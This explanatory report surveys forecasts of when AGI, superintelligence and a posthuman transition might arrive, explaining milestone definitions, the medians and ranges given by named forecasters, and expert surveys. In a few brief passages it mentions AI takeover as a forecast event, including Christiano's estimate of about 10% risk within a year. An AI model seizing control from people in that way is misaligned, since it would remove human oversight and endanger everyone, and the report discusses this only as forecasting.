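# How soon AGI and a posthuman transition might arrive, and why forecasters disagree

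## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at that work. A timeline is a forecast of when such a milestone will arrive, and careful forecasters give it as probabilities spread over many years. Some of them also forecast a posthuman transition, in which unmodified humans give way to enhanced people, minds copied into computers, or machine successors.

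Published dates for AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century and later. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about technology, but some of it arises because people use "AGI" to mean different events or quote different numbers from the same forecast.

### Where the idea came from

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought this would more likely than not begin within the twentieth century. He gave little attention to how much harder each further improvement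 is to find, and much of the current disagreement about the speed of an explosion is over that question.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when computers would match the human brain's processing power. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, gave a short version of the argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The retina sends the brain about a million signals ten times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to reproduce each signal, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at ten trillion instructions per second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal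 computer in forty. The compromise is a weak point in the estimate, because the gap between 1,000 and 100,000 equals about thirteen years of hardware growth. Moravec also acknowledged that the software would still have to be written.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the event, borrowing it from a remark by John von Neumann. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Past that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

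Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity is Near* describes the singularity as a period, rather than a single point, during which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected biological and machine intelligence to merge until most "human" intelligence was no longer biological.

Vinge used a single date for both the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era, which he expected to follow shortly after, perhaps within months or days. Forecasters today mostly forecast the two events separately.

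### The milestones in order

The most detailed series of milestones comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely replaces the term AGI with more precise tests, because people define AGI so differently.

The Automated Coder (AC) comes first. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company as having one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The company doesn't have to actually lay anyone off. The 2025 version instead required that a project with no human coders, and with AI using 5% of the company's computing capacity, move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

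Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has that skill too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The 2025 model allows a SAR only 1% of the company's computing capacity, because an AI that used all the chips would leave none for experiments.

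Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas an AI could pass both earlier tests and be useless at contract law. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It would only have to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half the country's AI computing capacity. TED-AI is the group's nearest equivalent to AGI. The top-expert standard is demanding, but the test is lenient in leaving out jobs done in person, such as plumbing and nursing.

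The group next defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A version of this test for AI research alone measures the gap in standard deviations, so if the best researcher is three above the median, the AI must be nine above. No real workforce contains such a person, so the group asks readers to imagine sampling researchers from parallel Earths, which suggests how hard the threshold would be to check. Speed alone would not be enough to reach it. Vinge made the same point when he doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would produce any human insight.

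Outside this ladder, people use the word AGI more loosely. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is much less than "virtually all", and valuable work includes physical work. Surveys of researchers tend to be about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including repairing roofs.

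The wording of a forecasting question can change the answer by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two dates are 69 years apart, though a newspaper might well report the milestones as the same thing.

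Some people give timelines for events rather than capabilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the first impact on the physical world, the point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone.

### What would count as posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could attain without new technology. He names three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the ability to appreciate music or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity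 to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to situations and other people.

One capacity beyond the human range is enough to make someone posthuman, so a person still vigorous at 170 would qualify even with an ordinary mind. Improvements within the human range do not count. Bostrom illustrates this with a story about a person who at first thinks more clearly, has a bad knee cured, and gives up television for jazz saxophone, but is still human. The person becomes posthuman only later, when they have passed their 170th birthday and have a language for thoughts that unaugmented people cannot have.

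The threshold for counting as posthuman is less clear than the AI milestones. "Greatly" isn't quantified, so two people could see the same medical advance and disagree about whether it was enough. Healthspan is also hard to judge because a treatment might arrive many decades before anyone had lived long enough to prove that it worked. A posthuman transition also requires more than one posthuman, since a single healthy 170-year-old would leave the world much as it was. The transition happens when enhanced humans, uploaded minds or machine successors become the main influence on events.

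Those are three quite different futures, and Moravec considered all of them. Enhancement improves a living human body and brain. He saw little long-term promise in it because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, protein tolerates only a narrow range of conditions, and a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

Uploading moves the mind into a computer. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the simulation. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running in the computer. Predicting when this technology will arrive does not settle whether the patient would survive or only a copy would.

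In succession, machines take over the leading role and people are left behind or die out, but no human being has to change. Bostrom's definition, read literally, would include a superintelligent machine that had never been human, if such a machine counts as a being, though his essay is about whether humans would benefit from becoming posthuman.

The routes also depend on different sciences. Medical advances could bring enhancement without AGI, and superintelligence could lead to succession even if medicine made no progress. A forecast of "a posthuman world by 2060" might therefore mean either that people live to 170 or that humans no longer exist.

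In the humanities, "posthumanism" refers instead to a critique of the idea that a human is a self-contained, rational individual who stands above the rest of nature. Writers such as N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti make this critique, which does not involve predicting a date.

### How to read a forecast

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 its authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI was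 2028 when *AI 2027* was published, and Lifland's was 2031.

An invented example shows how the most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose that in late 2025 a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, and spreads the other 46% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster sees only a 23% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of that year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Most AI forecasts are skewed in this direction, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very far in the future.

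When the group published new numbers at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old most likely year with the output of the new model, and so overstated how far the forecast had moved. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller delay than they reported, and it has moved again since. The newspapers had also used a third statistic, the date the model gives when every input is set to its middle value. That date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs, because slow values for a few inputs can add decades, while fast values can save only years.

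A range shows how uncertain a forecaster is, which a median alone does not. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart. Quoting only "2032" leaves out the possibility that it takes most of a lifetime. Some forecasts give a range of probabilities instead of dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which leaves open whether it is more likely than not.

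Their post also made its forecast conditional. All of its authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive, more likely than not, in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". An overall forecast must include the chance of a slowdown. To use invented numbers, the milestone might have a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown might be 30% likely. The overall chance would then be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%, which makes the milestone slightly unlikely even though nobody has changed their mind about the technology. The authors were calling for a pause or a slower pace, so they hoped the condition would fail. If a pause happened and the milestone didn't arrive in 2027, that would not show that they had been wrong.

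Adding conditions to a forecast makes it harder to score but more useful. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

### One history, two dates

Suppose the coming decades go as follows, and two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, correctly predict every event. The forecasters and the dates are invented.

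| Year | Event | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A leading company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Automated Coder |
| 2029 | The company prefers AI researchers to the best human team in the world | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| 2031 | AI could do 95% of remote jobs in the United States | TED-AI |
| 2033 | AI exceeds the best experts by twice their lead over the median professional | Superintelligence |
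| 2041 | Robots master the last manual jobs, at lower cost than people | HLMI |
| 2048 | Most employers have finally made the switch | Diffusion through the economy |
| 2060 | Enhanced people and uploaded minds hold most positions of influence | Posthuman transition |

Ruth expects AGI in 2031, because she means AI that can do the work of any expert at a desk. Omar expects it in 2041, because he means machines that can do every job. They agree on when each milestone will arrive and differ only in which one they call AGI. A minister who averages their dates and plans for 2036 has picked a year in which neither of them expects either milestone.

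Better definitions would not make all forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* together, gave medians three years apart for the same milestone.

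## When do prominent thinkers expect AGI?

At the end of 2026, the earliest dates that well-known forecasters gave for AGI were in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040, and several prominent doubters gave no date. Many of the forecasts of early AGI were only weeks old. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. Over the next two weeks, several forecasters moved their dates earlier.

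The table starts with the soonest dates. "Older" marks a statement from before mid-2026, which the person may since have abandoned.

| Person | Milestone meant | Date or probability | When stated | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI superhuman at anything digital | By the end of 2027 | August 2026 | None |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
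| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 | No slowdown |
| Ajeya Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation | November 2026 | Acceleration compounds |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Early 2027 to early 2028 | January 2025 (older) | None reported |
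| Sam Altman | The singularity | "On the eve" of it, no date | December 2026 | None |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | November 2026 | No slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 | No slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 | None reported |
| Ray Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | 2024 (older) | None |
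| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | November 2026 | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI that overtakes human intelligence | 2028 to 2043 | 2023 (older) | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | Superhuman AI | 2028 to 2043 | 2023 (older) | None |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | None |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Economic transformation by AI | Over decades | 2025 (older) | None |
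| Gary Marcus | AGI | Not in 2027 | December 2026 | None |
| Yann LeCun | Sudden superhuman AI | Will not happen | October 2026 | None |
| François Chollet | AGI | No date | 2024 (older) | None |

### 2027 or soon after

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project quickly moved their forecasts earlier. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, put a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. Three months later Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they credited METR's assessment more than any other evidence.

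Kokotajlo explained his view late that month in a conversation with Erdil, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though he said it might take until 2028 or 2029, and he expected progress to speed up a lot afterwards. Patel (2026) put this less carefully in his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, saying that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

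Paul Christiano used to lead work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) at OpenAI, and then headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He therefore thinks it is twice as likely not to arrive in that time. But by superintelligence he means systems much better than humans at almost everything, which is a higher bar than TED-AI, and his estimate is not far from the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for the easier milestone.

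Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). That estimate allows for the possibility that developers slow down. He told Patel that the risk would be significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, also mentions superintelligence within a year. She extrapolated from the present acceleration, assuming each gain kept speeding up the next, and called the result naive. She gave it no probability, so it should not be read as her median forecast. Her expectations had been shifting for months, though. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the software forecasts she had made in January already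 felt much too conservative.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, if nobody intervenes to slow things down.

The company heads in this group are less precise. Musk wrote on 31 August that by the end of 2027 AI would do anything digital, meaning anything "that doesn't require shaping atoms", at a superhuman level. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, compared this with Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Both milestones were less than two years away when Musk predicted them. Marcus offered him a million-dollar bet each time and got no answer.

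Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. That may no longer be his view, since FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* lists him among the people who moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026.

Altman's forecast is the vaguest. In a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, and called for limits on how far AI may improve itself. People don't agree on what would count as the singularity, so it is hard to see what could prove him wrong.

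### Around 2030

Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project less than it sounds. He puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down and there is still nothing close to one by the end of 2028, he will be surprised but not shocked. If the group's figure were 55% and his were 42%, they would disagree about whether it was more likely than not, but both should prepare for 2027 in much the same way. He objects to people who now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks a plan that depends on everything happening in 2027 is as bad as one that depends on having longer.

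Patel himself expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls that he had spent the past year and a half telling people that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still believes this, and he thinks it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore depends on later systems overcoming this weakness in learning.

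Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October that AGI was two to three years away. Earlier in the year he had said three to five, though Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that other outlets reported longer windows. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test" for it, in which an AI trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost every living physicist would presumably fail this test. If Hassabis holds to it, his forecast of 2028 or 2029 is bolder than the same forecast from someone who takes AGI to mean competent office work.

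Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI for more than two decades, and he kept it in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. His remarks in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) are about people expanding their minds through machines and give no new date. His forecast seemed implausibly early to most researchers in 2005, but it is now close to the middle of prominent thinkers' forecasts because many others have moved theirs towards it.

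Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, both gave ranges of 5 to 20 years in 2023, though Hinton said he had little confidence in his. That range, from 2028 to 2043, includes both Hassabis's date and Erdil's. Hinton and Bengio are now well known for their warnings about AI, but a person can be very worried about AI without expecting AGI soon.

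### 2040, or no date

Erdil's median of 2040 is the most distant of any given recently by the people here, but he doesn't dismiss the short forecasts. He told Patel there was a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In that scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computer chips, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

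Some readers of the METR assessment think others have over-reacted to it. Tadepalli largely backed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became uncomfortable with the conclusions forecasters were drawing from them. METR studied the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that nothing in the assessment should change their minds about that step.

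LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, said in Seoul in October that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not appear all at once and take control. He also said that present systems do not understand the physical world well enough, and that a new kind is needed that can predict what happens next (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. These are two of the skills that AI research uses most, so someone could accept everything he said in Seoul and still expect an Automated Coder quite soon.

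Marcus's latest forecast covers only 2027. He told a technology conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive that year, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Hassabis and Kurzweil could both agree with that. Marcus's doubts clearly extend well beyond 2027, but this forecast contradicts only the people at the top of the table.

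François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards AGI, often appears on lists of sceptics because he said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in October 2026. Chollet was complaining that the industry had put too much into large language models. He gave the length of a delay without saying when AGI would otherwise have come, so his remark does not imply a date. The models have also changed enormously since 2024.

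Others object to the question. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They are forecasting diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life, which could take decades even if a laboratory built TED-AI next year.

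### Which disagreements are about the word?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI has more or less arrived. He closed the press briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era". The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, states this more firmly than he did. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman at more length. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term now that it no longer serves as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

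Brockman says AGI is already here, Hassabis says it will arrive in 2028 or 2029, and Marcus says it won't arrive in 2027. Brockman and Hassabis could agree on every task Astra can and can't do and still give these answers if they define AGI differently. Astra can be useful for most office work and still be nowhere near able to derive general relativity, so it could meet one definition and fail the other.

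Erdil and Kokotajlo, on the other hand, disagree about what will happen. Patel asked them how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They agree that their disagreement is over how strong the feedback from AI research would be with a fixed supply of chips. LeCun and Christiano also disagree about what will happen. LeCun thinks a sudden jump is impossible, while Christiano sees a serious chance of one within a year.

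FutureSearch tried to avoid confusion over what "AGI" means by comparing only forecasts that fit one definition, AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it admits that the definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. It also found that most of the well-known people in AI either never make a specific prediction or don't update the one they make, so they are often the least useful people to follow for changes in expectations.

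### Do company heads shorten their dates to raise money?

The heads of AI companies have a financial incentive to predict AGI soon, because they need investors, who pay more for a company that might soon build it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice nonprofit, agrees and adds that people who run AI companies tend to be those who were already optimistic about AI, or they would have done something else. A chief executive who exaggerates to raise money is misleading people, but one who took the job because AGI seemed close may be sincere and still be wrong.

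Musk's record fits the charge best. He runs an AI business, his date slipped by two years, and he never attached a probability. Brockman made his remarks at a product launch. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Cotra notes that its filing for the sale says the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Anthropic has a reason to impress investors in such a filing, but they can sue if it misleads them.

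Other evidence fits the charge poorly. Amodei moved his date later between 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic was still raising money. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board and wants the labs to stop work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, which is unlikely to promote the company. LeCun doesn't seem to think that Amodei is lying, either. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. He also called executives' talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A cynic could answer that frightening talk also makes a product sound powerful, and this is hard to rule out.

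The main reply is that people without shares to sell have also moved their forecasts earlier. 80,000 Hours looked at five groups, including academic researchers and professional forecasters, and found that all five had shortened their estimates in recent years. In FutureSearch's data, everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. After METR's assessment, Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that huge changes "may well happen within months rather than years". Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards AI research being automated soon. FutureSearch also found that during 2025 only one of the forecasters it follows had moved earlier, while several, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, had moved later. Those who moved later would have had little reason to do so if they were just repeating the industry's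 sales pitch.

This reply is good, but it is weaker than the number of names suggests. The outsiders read and advise one another. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Häggström was reacting partly to Christiano. Most of the November changes also go back to one document about one company, and a dozen people updating on the same report are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. METR's investigators had deep access to Anthropic, which is far better than relying on press releases. But they redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, along with their reasons for thinking that AI was behind the continuing acceleration, so outside readers have to take that part on trust.

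Outsiders have interests as well, and excluding every forecaster who has one would leave almost no one in the table. Kokotajlo and Jurkovic want a pause or a much slower pace, and a near date makes that case more urgent. Jordan says that young researchers who resign from AI companies with public warnings know they will attract attention, and that it lets them feel virtuous. Sceptics have a stake too, since LeCun's company is betting on a different kind of AI and Marcus has spent years telling people that the current kind will disappoint them.

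Discounting the company heads' forecasts makes more sense than ignoring them. 80,000 Hours points out that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years". Mowshowitz suggests that many forecasters had been discounting the companies' statements too heavily. He asks why anyone needed to hear from three people at METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

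An employer's financial interest does not determine what its staff believe. Hassabis and Erdil both work at Google DeepMind, yet their dates are more than ten years apart. Some of that gap comes from their different milestones, since Erdil's full automation is probably harder to reach than Hassabis's AGI, but Google's financial interest can't explain the rest.

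## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

There are few well-known forecasters, and many of them read one another. Surveys and forecasting panels put the same question to hundreds or thousands of people, who mostly give later dates than the well-known forecasters do. Published AI researchers gave a median of 2047 in late 2023. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave 2033 in February 2026. A panel of AI experts gave 2050 in spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives this century. The three groups were predicting different things, and all of them answered before the evidence that changed many individual forecasts in November.

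### Published AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies from researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied.

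The best-known survey question is when HLMI will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", as Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey*, so the machines only have to be able to do the work, even if no employer has bought them.

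In 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. The 2023 forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and 80,000 Hours takes the 13-year shift as a sign that ChatGPT surprised AI researchers as much as everyone else.

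Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 replied, so respondents might not have been representative. As precautions, the team wrote to each researcher individually, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Just 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts cannot have dominated the results. AI Impacts did find that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply. Those who did reply expected HLMI sooner, so this bias, if anything, made the overall forecast later.

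The newest AI Impacts survey polled 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their view of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". On at least one task, though, they expected slower progress than the 2023 respondents did. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 group thought AI would need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The 2024 median was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in the same month that the survey was published, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

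### All tasks, or all occupations?

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. In 2023 the researchers it surveyed gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. In 2022 the gap was 104 years.

These answers are hard to reconcile, and Mowshowitz headed his discussion "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon, plumber or judge does. Full automation should therefore become possible at about the same time as HLMI.

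The occupations question was about when machines *could* do each job better and more cheaply, so slow adoption shouldn't delay the milestone. Sarma and colleagues instead describe the milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines are better at every task. It also suggests that they may not have thought carefully about the questions. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to versions of a question, so differences between the people answering can't account for the gap.

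The answers probably differ because the two wordings bring different things to mind. "Every task" is abstract, and an AI researcher may picture a very capable computer. "Every occupation" encourages people to think of the hardest job they can and then imagine a robot doing it.

Another pair of answers from 2023 is just as odd. The researchers gave about a 25% chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s, but their median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. The second chance should be at least as high as the first, because "every task" includes AI research. AI Impacts may have combined the individual answers differently for the two questions, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

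Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts, for example, asks some respondents how likely a milestone is by a given year, and asks others in which year its probability will reach a given level.

Planning around either 2047 or 2116 would therefore be a mistake. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and AI Impacts calls the numbers rough estimates. A later AI Impacts reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and always showing the spread between individuals. Showing the spread is clearly an improvement, but pooling is more doubtful because it produces a single date by averaging two contradictory answers. The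 shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more informative than either date, because the questions hardly changed and the forecasts for both milestones moved much earlier.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting political and economic events. The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI.

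The definition is demanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. An AI that beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it was mediocre at diplomacy. An AI that met every other requirement would also fail if its developer had not made it commercially available.

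The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' dates imply a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 only if AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the figure to 40% (0.8 × 50%).

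| By the end of | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the experts' overall median should be about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057.

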